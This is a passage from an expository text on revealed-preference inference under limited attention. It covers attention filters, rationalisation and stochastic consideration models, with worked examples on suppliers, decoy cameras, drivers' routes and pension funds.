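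*Attention Overload* lets the observer decide how far to trust choices from pairs. If someone chooses repeatedly between a and b, the observer might assume that she overlooks b at most 70 percent of the time. If she then picks a more than 70 percent of the time, she must sometimes have picked it with both options in view, so a is better. If the observer allows that she might always overlook one of the options, nothing can be inferred from pairs. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) avoids relying on pairs alone by inferring the preference from how relative choice probabilities differ between pairs and triples.

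The premise is clearly wrong when something other than the length of the menu affects the choice. The new employees in Goldin and Reck's study had only two options, to join the pension plan or not, and many still followed the default. Two mortgages, each with pages of conditions, may be harder to compare than ten sandwiches. When choosing from a pair, people may also pick the option they find easier to justify to themselves. Rationalisation, a model based on this idea, leads to exactly the same choices as categorize then choose but doesn't treat choices from pairs as preferences.

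Sometimes a larger menu helps people choose better. The diner who switched from salmon to steak on hearing about the frog's legs was better informed when he chose from the longer menu. An observer who relied on his choice from the two-dish menu would wrongly conclude that salmon was better for him.

People may also simplify within a pair by ignoring small differences. In the psychologist Amos Tversky's procedure, a person compares two options on the most important attribute and moves on to the next only if the difference is too small to matter. *Choice by lexicographic semiorders* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2009) extends this procedure to larger menus. Suppose a house buyer compares prices first, ignoring differences of up to $10,000, and then compares neighbourhoods. Three houses cost $300,000, $307,000 and $314,000, and the more a house costs, the better its neighbourhood. The buyer takes the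 second house over the first and the third over the second, but the first over the third. In this case the observer can at least see the cycle as a sign that the buyer is simplifying.

Manzini and Mariotti use the rational shortlist method to describe someone who chooses between payments at different dates. She first compares what the payments are worth to her today, and if the difference is too small to matter, she takes the larger payment. Suppose each year of delay reduces a payment's value to her by 10 percent, and she ignores differences of less than $3. Offered $100 now or $105 in a year, which is worth $94.50 to her today, she takes the $100. If both payments are postponed by ten years, they are worth $34.87 and $32.95 to her today. The difference is now less than $3, so she takes the $105.

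If today's value is the right measure of her welfare, she chooses the worse payment from the later pair. But her choices among these four payments obey WARP on every menu, because they contain no cycle and the rational shortlist method can't produce a menu effect. An observer who used the transitive version of categorize then choose would rank the later $105 above the later $100, and couldn't discover the mistake from any further choices among the four payments.

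## Limited attention and the need for a justification

Categorize then choose relies on people comparing both options whenever there are only two. But people can overlook an option even then. The driver who takes the best route that comes to mind may forget one of two open roads. Marketing researchers call the options a person compares the "consideration set", and several models of choice allow this set to leave out part of any menu. In these models, the person picks the option in the set that ranks highest in their welfare ordering. The observer sees the menu and the choice, but not the set.

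If the consideration set could contain any of the options on the menu, every preference ordering would fit every choice, because the person might consider only the option she chooses. The observer therefore has to assume something about how the consideration set changes with the menu.

### Attention filters

Masatlioglu and colleagues assume that removing an option the person hadn't noticed doesn't change what she notices. They call a rule for forming consideration sets an attention filter if it has this property. If Γ(S) is the consideration set from menu S, and S \ x is the same menu without x, then

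Γ(S) = Γ(S \ x) whenever x is not in Γ(S).

Someone who doesn't know that a computer exists, and doesn't suspect that she is missing anything, won't react when the shop stops selling it. The property also holds for someone who knows the whole menu and deliberately chooses which options to investigate. Suppose she has four options, a, b, c and d, and thinks that only a and b are worth investigating. If d becomes unavailable, she has no reason to start looking at c, because she could have done that before, and no reason to drop a or b. This is true however difficult or expensive it is to investigate, and whatever she expects to find. The exception is when she learns something from the menu, as the diner did on finding out that the kitchen served frog's legs.

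Many common shortcuts are attention filters:

- looking only at the first page of search results
- comparing only the three cheapest suppliers, or only the most advertised products
- considering only the cheapest car, the safest car and the most fuel-efficient car
- visiting only the bike shop with the largest selection.

For instance, the three cheapest suppliers are still the three cheapest if a more expensive one goes out of business. The observer doesn't need to know which shortcut the person uses, as long as it has this property.

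### What a switch reveals

The inference from the driver's cycle works for any menu. Suppose the person picks x, but picks something else when y is removed. If she hadn't noticed y, she would have picked x again. So she noticed y and picked x anyway, which means she prefers x to y.

For example, a firm buys from one of four suppliers. Supplier a is the cheapest, followed by b, c and d. The firm's buyer compares only the two cheapest suppliers available and picks the one with better quality, which is always the more expensive of the two. The observer doesn't know her shortcut or her ranking.

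| Suppliers available | Suppliers she compares | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | a, b | b |
| b, c, d | b, c | c |
| c, d | c, d | d |

She switches from b to c when a drops out, so b is better than a. She switches from c to d when b drops out as well, so c is better than b and, by transitivity, better than a. The observer can't place d, which is really the best supplier, because she never switches away from d when another supplier drops out and never switches between the others when d drops out. That leaves four possible orderings, one for each position d could have.

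Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that the observer can infer only the comparisons revealed by such switches and those that follow from them by transitivity. To see why, take any ordering that agrees with all of these comparisons. Suppose that in every menu the person notices only her pick and the options worse than it. Her pick is then the best option she notices. These consideration sets also form an attention filter. If she overlooks z, then z is better than her pick. Removing z can't change her pick, because a change would reveal that the pick was better than z. She therefore still notices the same options. Every ordering that agrees with the inferred comparisons is thus a candidate.

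A chain of these comparisons can rank option A above option B even though the person always picks B over A. Masatlioglu and colleagues show this with the example of a customer who visits only a supermarket's first aisle.

An attention filter and an ordering can explain the choices if and only if the inferred comparisons contain no cycle. Three options can't produce a cycle, because only the choice from the full menu can reveal anything, and it can show only that the chosen option is better than others. With four options, a cycle is possible, so the choices can refute the model. For example, someone might pick a from a, b and c, but c once b is removed, which implies that a is better than b. If she also picks b from a, b and d, but d once a is removed, b must be better than a, which completes a cycle.

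The observer can also work out what the person overlooked. The buyer picks b from the full menu although c is better, so she can't have noticed c and would still pick b if c went out of business. Masatlioglu and colleagues point out that this information matters to a firm with an unpopular product, because the firm needs different remedies for customers who dislike the product and customers who have never noticed it.

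### Decoys

In the camera experiment, adding camera C, which was worse than B on both counts, drew people from A to B. Marketers call C a decoy. Suppose a shopper picks A when only A and B are available, but B when C is there too. When she is offered C and just one of the others, she picks the other camera.

Removing C makes her switch from B to A, so she noticed C and still chose B, which means B is better than C. The observer could have guessed that B beats C from the specifications. The choices don't show whether A or B is better, which anyone advising the shopper would want to know. Three rankings, from best to worst, remain possible: A-B-C, B-A-C and B-C-A. If B is better than A, she overlooked B when only A and B were on offer, and the decoy helped by drawing her attention to it. If A is better, the decoy led her to overlook A.

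Suppose the shop now adds camera D, a decoy for A. Masatlioglu and colleagues cite an experiment by Teppan and Felfernig in which showing a decoy for each of two products led people to choose as if there were no decoys. If the shopper goes back to A, her choices violate Weak WARP, so an attention filter can explain them but shortlisting and categorising can't. The observer then infers that A is better than D and that B is better than C, but still can't compare A with B.

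If the choices obey WARP, the observer learns nothing about the preference, as with a shortlister's second criterion. Other evidence can help. If eye-tracking shows that the shopper looked at A before picking B from the three cameras, then B is better than A, and she must have overlooked B when she picked A from the pair. The observer could instead assume that the shopper always considers at least two options, in which case her choices from pairs reveal the whole ordering. But that assumption would make A the better camera, so the eye-tracking data would refute it.

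### Options that need a justification

A person may also pass over an option that she has noticed and wants, because she can't justify choosing it. Cherepanov, Feddersen and Sandroni (2013) model this behaviour in *Rationalization*. They trace the idea to the psychoanalyst Ernest Jones, who wrote in 1908 that people feel they must be able to explain their conduct. Feddersen also discusses the idea in Kellogg Insight's *Rationalization in Decision Making*.

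In their main example, a woman goes to the cinema when the alternative is to stay at work, but stays at work if she could also visit a relative in hospital. She likes the cinema best and the hospital least, and she can tell herself two stories. In one, her work is urgent, so it comes first. In the other, her work can wait, so the relative comes first, then the cinema, then work. When the hospital isn't an option, she can justify the cinema by telling herself that her work can wait. When it is an option, the cinema doesn't come first in either story. She can then justify only work or the hospital, and she prefers work.

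Cherepanov and colleagues call these stories rationales. A rationale ranks some options above others but need not rank every pair. The person can justify an option if at least one of her rationales ranks it above everything else on the menu. She picks the option she likes best among those she can justify.

If a decision maker can justify choosing an option from a large menu, she can still justify it when other options are removed, because the rationale that ranked it above everything else still does. But adding options can make a choice impossible to justify. Cherepanov and colleagues remark that someone might be able to justify killing if the only alternative is to die, but not if there is also a way to avoid any death.

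The observer can use this to infer a preference when the person picks y from a large menu but x from a smaller one that contains both. She could justify y on the large menu, so she could also justify it on the smaller one. She picked x anyway, so she prefers x to y. In the example, the observer infers that she prefers the cinema to work.

Cherepanov and colleagues prove that the observer can again infer only these comparisons and those that follow from them by transitivity. The choices fit the model if and only if the comparisons contain no cycle. As with attention filters, choices among three options always fit the model. If the preference itself may contain cycles, the choices only have to satisfy Weak WARP.

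### An excuse to sit alone

In a 1979 experiment by Snyder and colleagues, subjects could watch a film alone or with a person in a wheelchair. They tended to sit with the other person when both options offered the same film, but to sit alone when the films differed. One explanation is that they wanted to avoid the person in the wheelchair, but could do so only when a different film gave them an excuse.

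Cherepanov and colleagues ask what it would take to establish this. They imagine one subject who makes the following choices, including one from all three options, which the experiment did not offer:

| Options | Choice |
|---|---|
| Film 1 alone, film 1 with the other person | Film 1 with the other person |
| Film 2 alone, film 1 with the other person | Film 2 alone |
| Film 1 alone, film 2 alone | Film 1 alone |
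| All three | Film 2 alone |

She picks film 1 alone from a pair and film 2 alone from the full menu, so she prefers film 1 alone to film 2 alone. Liking film 2 better therefore wasn't her reason for leaving the other person to see it. But the observer can't yet conclude that she wanted to avoid the person, because she might like film 1 with the other person best of all and be unable to justify choosing it when she could see film 2 alone.

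This seems far-fetched, and the observer can rule it out by assuming that she could have justified sitting with the other person instead of seeing film 2 alone. Since she saw film 2 alone, she must have preferred that to sitting with the other person. She likes seeing film 1 alone even better, so she would rather see film 1 alone than with the other person. The accusation of prejudice rests partly on an assumption about what she could justify, which the observer can't confirm from her choices.

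The accusation also depends on the pairwise cycle. Cherepanov and colleagues prove that an observer can conclude that someone chose against her preference between two options only if her pairwise choices contain a cycle and the observer assumes that her preference has none. If she always sat with the other person, the observer could not infer any reluctance from her choices.

When several explanations fit, Cherepanov and colleagues suggest keeping only those that treat no more options as unjustifiable than necessary. If the choices from pairs contain no cycle, only one ordering remains, and the observer can read it from those pairs. If the choices obey WARP, it is the ordering that standard revealed preference would give. This makes the model much more informative, but it amounts to assuming that people can justify either option in a pair, so it would misidentify the preferences of someone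 who could never justify choosing what she really wants.

Cherepanov and colleagues also discuss a case that the model explains badly. In a field study of university fundraising, some people gave when asked for a small donation, but gave nothing when asked for either a small or a large one. The model implies that they preferred a small donation to none, but couldn't justify it once they could also give more. Cherepanov and colleagues find this implausible because a small donation is easy to justify. One could reply that a small donation looks stingy next to a large one.

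It is also less clear in this model that the observer should treat the preference as the person's welfare. Cherepanov and colleagues mention a patient who wants a life-saving procedure but would refuse it because of a moral prohibition. They leave open whether someone acting for the patient should follow the preference or the choice. The case for following the preference is easier to make when the person didn't notice the better option.

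### Crowded shelves

In *When more is less*, Lleras, Masatlioglu and colleagues (2017) also model people who overlook options, but with a different restriction. They assume that a shopper who notices a product on a crowded supermarket shelf also notices it when there are fewer products around it. In symbols, if x is in Γ(T), and S is a smaller menu drawn from T that still contains x, then x is in Γ(S).

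If the shopper picks y from a large menu, she noticed it there, so she also notices it on any smaller menu that includes it. If she picks x from that smaller menu, she prefers x to y. So whenever a larger menu makes her switch between two options that were also on the smaller one, she ends up worse off. The observer can use the same rule when the shopper is limited by what she can justify rather than by what she notices, because if she can justify an option on a large menu, she can also justify it on a smaller one.

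Choices alone can't distinguish this limited consideration model from rationalisation with a transitive preference, but knowing what the person noticed sometimes can. Cherepanov and colleagues retell an anecdote about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went to a bookshop to buy an encyclopaedia. He found two and bought neither, though he would have bought either if it had been the only one there. Both models imply that he would have been better off with an encyclopaedia, whereas an attention filter would imply the opposite. Schelling told the story himself, so he presumably hadn't overlooked either encyclopaedia or the option of leaving without one. He may instead have found it hard to justify choosing one over the other.

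Under the rule for crowded shelves, the observer draws different conclusions about the firm's buyer. She picks b from all four but c from b, c and d, so she prefers c to b. She picks c from b, c and d but d from c and d, so she prefers d to c. The observer can rank d under this rule, but not a.

Comparing the two cheapest suppliers satisfies both restrictions, because a supplier that is among the two cheapest in a large group is also among the two cheapest in a smaller one. An observer who was confident of both could therefore infer her whole ranking, d-c-b-a. More generally, if removing y makes a person switch from x to z, then z is better than x and x is better than y. The two restrictions together also settle the driver's cycle and the camera example:

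| Choices | Attention filter | Crowded shelf, or need for a justification | Attention filter and crowded shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer with four suppliers | c-b-a, d unknown | d-c-b, a unknown | d-c-b-a |
| Driver's cycle | A better than B | C better than A | C-A-B |
| Camera with a decoy | B better than C | A better than B | A-B-C |

Not every shortcut satisfies both conditions. Suppose someone visits only the bike shop with the largest selection. If that shop sells out of enough bikes, she goes to another shop and no longer sees the bikes left in the first. Her rule is an attention filter, but it violates the crowded-shelf condition. Schelling's case is the reverse. He couldn't justify either encyclopaedia when both were there, but he could have justified one if the other had been removed. Removing an option he wasn't considering would then have brought another into consideration, which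 an attention filter doesn't allow.

Some people satisfy neither restriction. Cherepanov and colleagues borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which someone finds it awkward to take the most comfortable chair. Suppose he always takes the second most comfortable. With four chairs, his choices follow the same pattern as those of the buyer who always ends up with the second cheapest supplier. An observer who assumed both restrictions would conclude that he likes the least comfortable chair best, and could not tell from his choices that this was wrong.

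### Does attention behave like this?

There is good evidence that people overlook options. Masatlioglu and colleagues cite Goeree's work on the personal computer market, where buyers' ignorance of some models was enough to explain the high markups. They also cite experiments by Lehmann and Pan in which new products produced decoy effects by changing which products people considered.

Inattention is a less convincing explanation of the camera experiment, where the question described only two or three cameras. Another possibility is that C gives people a reason to choose B. Cherepanov and colleagues' model of rationalisation can't easily capture this, because in it a longer menu can only make options harder to justify. The shopper would switch to B only if adding C left her unable to justify A. But any sensible rationale for ranking A above B should also support ranking A above C, since C is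 worse than B on both counts.

In *Improving Rationality by Increasing Attention*, Chung, Doren and colleagues (2025) gave people drugs that improve attention to test whether inattention causes inconsistent choices. They randomly assigned 160 healthy adults to reboxetine (which raises levels of the brain chemical noradrenaline), methylphenidate (Ritalin), nicotine or a placebo. Each participant then chose from 20 menus of 11 lotteries, with up to 15 seconds per menu. Every lottery paid one of two amounts with equal probability, and some were plainly worse than others on the same menu. For example, nobody who wants more money should take an even chance of 49 or 22 francs when they could have an even chance of 108 or 27.

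Participants who took the placebo chose such a dominated lottery 3.4 percent of the time, compared with 1.9 percent for those who took reboxetine. In the placebo group, 25 of the 40 participants never chose one, while 34 of the 40 in the reboxetine group never did. Reboxetine also reduced cycles in the preferences that people's choices implied. The other two drugs had smaller effects, most of which were not statistically significant.

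Eye-tracking suggests that reboxetine helped by directing attention to undominated lotteries. Participants who took it looked at one about a tenth of a second sooner, and spent a larger share of their time on them. They didn't look at significantly more options or take significantly longer to decide. Chung and colleagues also found no systematic effect on attitudes to risk, which might otherwise have explained the improvement.

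These results have some weaknesses. The statistical comparisons adjust for the stress hormone cortisol, which reboxetine also raises, so they estimate the drug's effect through attention rather than its overall effect. One of the six measures of rationality moved slightly in the wrong direction, though not significantly. Still, the experiment is fairly strong evidence that inattention causes some inconsistent choices. It can't show whether attention satisfies either restriction, because every menu had 11 lotteries, so no menu was contained in another.

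Testing the restrictions themselves requires menus that overlap in this way. Choices that fit the crowded-shelf condition always satisfy Weak WARP, and most subjects in Manzini and Mariotti's experiment satisfied it. This gives some support to limited consideration and rationalisation, but just as much to categorising.

The experiment by de Lara and Dean is more directly about attention. People make mistakes on longer menus, as we would expect if crowding makes options harder to notice. But they also tend to give up after seeing poor values, which can violate the crowded-shelf condition. Suppose a shopper sees a promising product at the top of a list and keeps looking until she finds one she likes. If the promising product sells out, she may give up sooner and miss a product on the shorter list that she noticed on the longer one. Her behaviour is still compatible with an attention filter,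 because she reacts only to products she has seen.

The satisficing experiment by Caplin and colleagues raises a problem for both restrictions, because the students' threshold depended on the number of options. Suppose a person looks at options worth 8, 12 and 20, in that order, and takes the first one worth at least 10 when there are three options, or at least 7 when there are two. With all three available, she takes the option worth 12 and never sees the one worth 20. If the option worth 20 is removed, her threshold falls to 7 and she takes the option worth 8. An observer who assumed an attention filter would infer that 12 is better than 20, and one who assumed the crowded-shelf condition would infer that 8 is better than 12.

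The students' threshold rose only gradually as menus got longer, so removing one option from a long menu would probably change it little. This favours the rule for attention filters, which compares menus that differ by a single option. The rule for crowded shelves can compare a menu of 40 options with a menu of two, where a change in how hard people look is much more likely to mislead the observer.

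## Inference from choice probabilities

The attention models described so far assume that a person notices the same options every time she faces the same menu. But she might search on her phone one day and her laptop the next, see different products, and choose differently. An observer who watches her choose from each menu many times can record how often she picks each option. The observer can also get these frequencies from many people who each choose once, but then has to assume something about how much those people have in common.

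How often a person picks an option depends on how often she notices it as well as how much she likes it, so the option she picks most often may not be the one she likes best.

### Noticing options at random

Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, suppose that a person notices each option a with a fixed probability γ(a), whatever else is on the menu and whatever else she notices. She picks the best option she notices, according to an ordering that never changes. If she notices nothing, she takes a default, such as leaving the shop without buying. She therefore picks a from menu A when she notices a and overlooks everything better:

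p(a, A) = γ(a) × ∏<sub>b in A, b ≻ a</sub> (1 − γ(b)).

Suppose a customer prefers x to y, but notices x on only 30 percent of her visits and y on 90 percent.

| Available | Buys x | Buys y | Buys nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | 30% | 63% | 7% |
| y only | – | 90% | 10% |
| x only | 30% | – | 70% |

When x and y are both available, she buys x whenever she notices it, which happens 30 percent of the time. She buys y when she notices y but not x, which happens 0.9 × 0.7 = 63 percent of the time. She therefore buys x less often than y, even though x is the better option.

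The observer can tell which product the shopper prefers by seeing what she buys when one of them sells out. Without x, she buys y 90 percent of the time, up from 63 percent, because she had sometimes passed over y for x. Without y, she still buys x 30 percent of the time, because she never passed over x for y. So she prefers x. The observer can also work out how often she notices x, since 1 − 0.63/0.9 = 0.3.

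An economist using the multinomial logit model, which is popular in applied work, would interpret the same sales differently. In that model, each option has a positive value, and the probability of choosing an option is proportional to its value. The economist would conclude that y is worth about twice as much as x and predict that x's share of sales rises to 30/37, or 81 percent, when y sells out.

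Choice frequencies can also reveal where route C ranks for the driver with the pairwise cycle, which remained unknown under an attention filter. Suppose the driver ranks the routes A, B, C from best to worst, thinks of them 40, 50 and 90 percent of the time respectively, and takes the train if no open route comes to mind.

| Open routes | A | B | C | Train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40% | 30% | 27% | 3% |
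| A, B | 40% | 30% | – | 30% |
| B, C | – | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| A, C | 40% | – | 54% | 6% |

The most frequent choices follow the familiar pattern of A from all three, A over B, B over C, and C over A. But closing C doesn't change how often the driver takes A. If C were better than A, the driver would take A more often with C closed. The driver takes B more often when A is closed and C more often when B is closed, so A ranks above B and B above C. In an earlier version of the article, Manzini and Mariotti (2012) use this pattern of choices to show how frequencies can rank two options that a single choice from each menu leaves unranked.

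### Testing the model

Manzini and Mariotti measure the effect of removing b on a by the ratio of a's frequency without b to its frequency with b. If every option sometimes gets chosen and the observer has frequencies from all menus, the model fits exactly when two conditions hold:

- **Asymmetry:** if removing b changes how often the person picks a, removing a doesn't change how often she picks b.
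- **Menu independence:** removing b has the same effect on a in every menu that contains both. It also has the same effect on the default in every menu that contains b.

In the shop, removing x multiplies the frequency of buying nothing by 1.43, whether y is on the menu (from 7 to 10 percent) or not (from 70 to 100 percent). Suppose instead that sales of y had risen only to 80 percent when x sold out. Asymmetry would still hold, because removing y would have no effect on sales of x. But removing x would multiply the frequency of buying nothing by 2.86 with y on the menu and still by 1.43 without it, so the observer should reject the model. Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Supplement to "Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets"*, use examples like this to show that neither condition implies the other.

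The default provides much of the information. With three options, the observer can calculate how often the person notices each one just from how often she picks nothing. If p₀ is the frequency of the default,

γ(A) = 1 − √[p₀(A, B) × p₀(A, C) / p₀(B, C)].

For the driver, this is 1 − √(0.30 × 0.06/0.05) = 0.4, which the observer can work out from the train journeys without knowing which route is better.

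Shops' sales records often leave out people who bought nothing. Suppose our customer looks again whenever she notices neither product, so she always buys something. She then buys x 32 percent of the time and y 68 percent. If either sells out, she always buys the other, so the observer learns nothing from the removal. Sales would be the same if y were better and she noticed y about 65 percent of the time and x 90 percent.

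The assumption that attention doesn't depend on the menu is also essential. Manzini and Mariotti prove that if the probability of noticing an option can vary freely from menu to menu, any choice frequencies between 0 and 1 fit any preference ordering. They defend the assumption by citing work by van Nierop and colleagues on household purchases, which found little correlation between noticing one brand and noticing another. But in the experiment by de Lara and Dean, people wrongly kept the default far more often on long menus than on short ones, which counts against the assumption for long menus. If people noticed each alternative with a fixed probability, adding alternatives could not have made this mistake more common.

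Even a perfect fit doesn't show that the customer overlooks anything. She might see both products every time, but be in the mood for x on 30 percent of her visits and for y on 90 percent. Manzini and Mariotti point out that she would then choose in exactly the same way. The two explanations differ in how she would react if a waiter brought her x when she had ordered y. She'd be pleased if she had overlooked x on the menu, but not if she wasn't in the mood for it. The observer rules out the second explanation only by assuming that her preference never changes.

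### Random categories

People often notice similar options together. In Aguiar's *Random categorization and bounded rationality* (2017), one category of options comes to mind at random on each occasion, and the person picks the best available option in it. If nothing in the category is on the menu, she takes the default. Each category has a fixed probability of coming to mind, and categories can overlap. Independent attention is the special case in which every group of options is a category, and its probability is the chance that she notices exactly those options when she notices each one independently.

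In an earlier version of the article, Aguiar (2016) gives the example of an election with three candidates. All voters prefer a to b and b to c, but they consider only candidates who share their region, ethnicity or religion. One sixth of voters consider a and b, two thirds consider b and c, and one sixth consider only c. So b wins with two thirds of the vote, and a and c get a sixth each.

If b withdraws, c's share rises from one sixth to five sixths, while a's doesn't change. If a withdraws, b's share rises to five sixths. The observer infers that one candidate is better than another whenever removing the first changes the second's share, which gives the ranking a-b-c. If these comparisons form a cycle, the choices can't fit the model. The observer can also recover the categories and their probabilities from how often people choose nothing. For instance, if only a and b are running, the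 sixth who abstain are those who consider neither.

This electorate violates Manzini and Mariotti's conditions. If a withdrew from a race against b, none of a's voters would abstain, because everyone who considers a also considers b. With independent attention, some of a's voters would have overlooked b and would abstain.

The conclusion that a is best for everyone depends on all the voters sharing one ranking. The largest group may prefer candidates of their own ethnicity, in which case b is better for them. Aguiar shows that any frequencies the model can produce could also come from people who consider every option but whose preferences differ.

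### Assuming less about attention

Neither model can explain the camera experiment, in which adding the inferior camera C raised B's share. In both, adding an option can only reduce how often people choose the others. (Aguiar's earlier version also has a variant that allows such increases, but it does so by giving some categories negative weights, which are hard to interpret as probabilities.)

Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *A Random Attention Model*, make a much weaker assumption, which they call monotonic attention. If μ(T | S) is the probability that the person considers exactly the options in T when the menu is S, then

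μ(T | S) ≤ μ(T | S \ a) whenever a is not in T.

In other words, removing an option from the menu never makes the person less likely to consider any particular set of the remaining options. Attention filters, mixtures of them and independent attention all have this property. An example of a mixture is looking at the first page of results on whichever device is at hand.

Cattaneo and colleagues show that if removing b makes a person pick a less often, she must prefer a to b. When she picks a without noticing b, a is the best of the options she considers. Removing b leaves her at least as likely to consider those same options, and a is still the best of them. So if she picks a less often overall, some of the lost choices must come from occasions when she noticed b and picked a over it.

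In the camera experiment, removing C lowers B's share, so B is better than C. An attention filter leads to the same conclusion, and the observer still can't compare A with B. However, the inference requires all respondents to share one ranking and differ only in what they notice. That seems unlikely, since some people care more about ratings and others about megapixels. *A Random Attention and Utility Model* (Kashaev and Aguiar, 2021) allows preferences to differ between people, as long as the mix of preferences is the same for every menu.

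Monotonic attention is a weak assumption, but it is testable because the comparisons inferred from it must not form a cycle. Suppose a driver always takes A over B, B over C, and C over A, but takes each route some of the time when all three are open. Closing B lowers A's share to zero, which implies that A is better than B. Similarly, closing C lowers B's share to zero, which implies that B is better than C, and closing A lowers C's share to zero, which implies that C is better than A. These comparisons form a cycle. An attention filter could explain any fixed choices among three options, so choice frequencies allow a stricter test.

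Cattaneo and colleagues also show what can go wrong when the observer assumes too much. Their shopper likes c best, then a, then b. She uses two search engines on several devices, which show her different numbers of products in different orders. Her purchases are as follows:

| Available | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 50% | 15% | 35% |
| a, b | 85% | 15% | – |
| a, c | 15% | – | 85% |
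| b, c | – | 30% | 70% |

Brady and Rehbeck's model, in which each possible consideration set occurs in proportion to its weight, fits these figures perfectly. But it implies that she ranks the products a-b-c, when c is her favourite. An observer who assumes monotonic attention correctly infers that she prefers a to b, because removing b lowers a's share from 50 to 15 percent, but cannot rank c.

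Assuming only monotonic attention is cautious, but the observer then learns nothing unless removing an option makes another less popular. This never happens in Manzini and Mariotti's model, so the observer could infer nothing from the customer's purchases of x and y, or from the driver's journeys in the earlier table. To learn more from such data, Cattaneo and colleagues add an assumption about attention to pairs, similar to the one in *Attention Overload*.

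Real frequencies also contain sampling error, so a small fall in an option's share may be due to chance. Cattaneo and colleagues turn each possible preference ordering into a list of inequalities and test whether the data violate any of them by more than chance would explain. With five options and data from every menu, each ordering gives 80 inequalities. They tested the method on simulated data, with 50 to 400 choices from each of 26 menus. With monotonic attention as the only assumption, the method could at best rank the four worst options in these simulations, and no amount of data would have shown where the best option belonged.

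If the observer also sees what the person was shown, choices can reveal how much advertising affects attention. Cheung, Lin and Sheu (2026), in *Revealed Attentional Interference*, assume that an advertisement makes the person consider the products in it with some fixed probability. If a shopper sees an advertisement for her favourite product on every visit but buys it on only 30 percent of them, the advertisement makes her consider it at most 30 percent of the time. If her choices violate monotonic attention, the observer can attribute the violation to advertising and also calculate a minimum effect. The paper illustrates this with simulated data.

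### The most likely ordering

Frequencies are also useful when the observer has a person's whole rankings and suspects mistakes in them. Rubinstein and Salant suggest using probabilistic distortion functions to look for the most likely welfare ordering. The observer can then draw different conclusions about a voter who answers L-C-R in 99 surveys and C-R-L in one than about a voter who gives each answer 50 times.

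Suppose voters give their true ranking 77 percent of the time, each of the two rankings that swap one pair of neighbours 10 percent of the time, and each of the other three 1 percent of the time. For the voter with 99 identical answers, the most likely true ranking is L-C-R, since it requires only one large mistake, while C-L-R requires 100 small ones.

For the voter who is evenly split, C-L-R is the most likely. If it is correct, both answers are small mistakes, and the probability of giving one of each is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If L-C-R is correct, one answer is right and the other is a large mistake, so the probability is 0.77 × 0.01 = 0.0077. The same is true if C-R-L is correct. Over 50 such pairs of answers, C-L-R makes the data more than 400,000 times as likely as L-C-R or C-R-L does.

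This result depends on the assumed probabilities. If each large mistake had a probability of 2 percent and the true ranking 74 percent, the second figure would be 0.0148, and L-C-R and C-R-L would tie for most likely. The calculation also treats mistakes in different surveys as independent. If a voter remembers an earlier answer and repeats it, the observer gets less evidence than the same number of independent answers would provide.

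Rubinstein and Salant trace this approach to Condorcet's theory of voting. Suppose people rank each pair correctly with the same probability, above one half, and make their mistakes independently. The most likely ranking is then the one that disagrees with the fewest of their pairwise comparisons. The evenly split voter always puts the Centre above the Right, but puts the Left above each of them half the time. Three rankings therefore tie, so the observer can't tell where the Left belongs.

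The observer can compare conjectures in the same way and keep the one that fits best, instead of pooling the candidate rankings from all of them. For example, a perfectly rational voter whose true ranking is L-C-R would be certain to answer L-C-R 100 times out of 100. With the first set of error probabilities above, the chance of 100 correct answers is less than one in 200 billion. But comparing fit can't distinguish a perfectly rational voter from one who always displays the reverse of their true ranking.

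### Estimating attention and preference from market data

In markets, prices vary much more than menus do. *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (Bhattacharya and Martin, 2026) reviews several ways to use this price variation to separate attention from preference. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl rely on a symmetry in how demand responds to prices. If people consider every product, and having more money doesn't change which one they prefer, then raising the price of product 1 affects demand for product 2 exactly as much as raising the price of product 2 affects demand for product 1. This symmetry can fail if prices affect attention. For example, households may look at rival energy suppliers only when their own supplier raises its price. The rivals then gain customers when that supplier raises its price, but gain few by cutting their own prices, because hardly any households are looking.

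Bhattacharya and Martin show that the symmetry can also fail when everyone considers every product. In one case of their example, leftover money is worth 1.5 times as much to people who choose product 1 as to people who choose product 2. Raising the price of product 1 by £1 therefore shifts 1.5 times as much demand to product 2 as the same rise in the price of product 2 shifts to product 1. An economist who ruled out such income effects would wrongly attribute the asymmetry to inattention. Income effects matter more for cars than for groceries, because a car takes up a larger part of a buyer's budget. Symmetry doesn't prove full attention either, since it also holds if people overlook some products but prices don't affect which ones.

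In one approach, Barseghyan and colleagues restrict preferences and assume that everyone considers at least a certain number of options. In another, they assume that people differ along a single dimension, such as how much they dislike risk, and that moving along it switches the preference between two options at most once.

Without restrictions like these, attention and preference may be impossible to separate. Bhattacharya and Martin prove that if prices don't affect what people consider, any demand that limited attention can produce could also come from people who consider everything but strongly dislike some of the options. One way to tell the difference would be to offer a subsidy so large that almost everyone would want the product, since anyone who still didn't take it must not have considered it.

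Yet the economist can work out how price changes affect welfare without settling the question. Suppose a school plans to raise its fee from £10,000 to £12,000, and the economist wants to know how many families would need more than £1,000 in compensation. They are the families who would still choose the school if the fee were £11,000 and they received an extra £1,000. At the school, such a family would be exactly as well off as before, and it would prefer this to having the extra £1,000 at any other school it considers. So £1,000 can't make up for the full increase. If 24 percent of families would choose the school at that fee and income, 24 percent would need more than £1,000. The economist needs to predict this demand, but doesn't need to know which other schools each family considers.

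This assumes that the fee doesn't change which schools a family considers. Bhattacharya and Martin cite evidence from American car insurance and banking that people decide which providers to investigate before they see the prices. The assumption is less plausible for online shoppers who filter out everything above a certain price. If people consider fewer products as prices rise, the economist can only put bounds on the compensation they need, and has to know roughly how many people are affected.

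The method also takes people's attention as given. An economist could use it to estimate how much a tax on y would cost the customer in the first example, but not whether she would gain if the shop moved x to where she could see it.

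## Telling one decision process from another

An employee can put her pension savings in one of three funds, x, y and z. She picks x when all three are available, but when only two are, she picks y over x, z over x and y over z. Her employer is about to cut the range to a single fund and wants to keep the one that is best for her.

| Funds on offer | Choice |
|---|---|
| x, y, z | x |
| x, y | y |
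| x, z | z |
| y, z | y |

She picks fund y over each of the other two funds in pairwise choices, but not from the full menu. This is a menu effect, so neither a single ordering nor the rational shortlist method can explain her choices. An attention filter, categories or the need for a justification can each explain them, but they lead to different conclusions about which fund the employer should keep.

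### One set of choices, three answers

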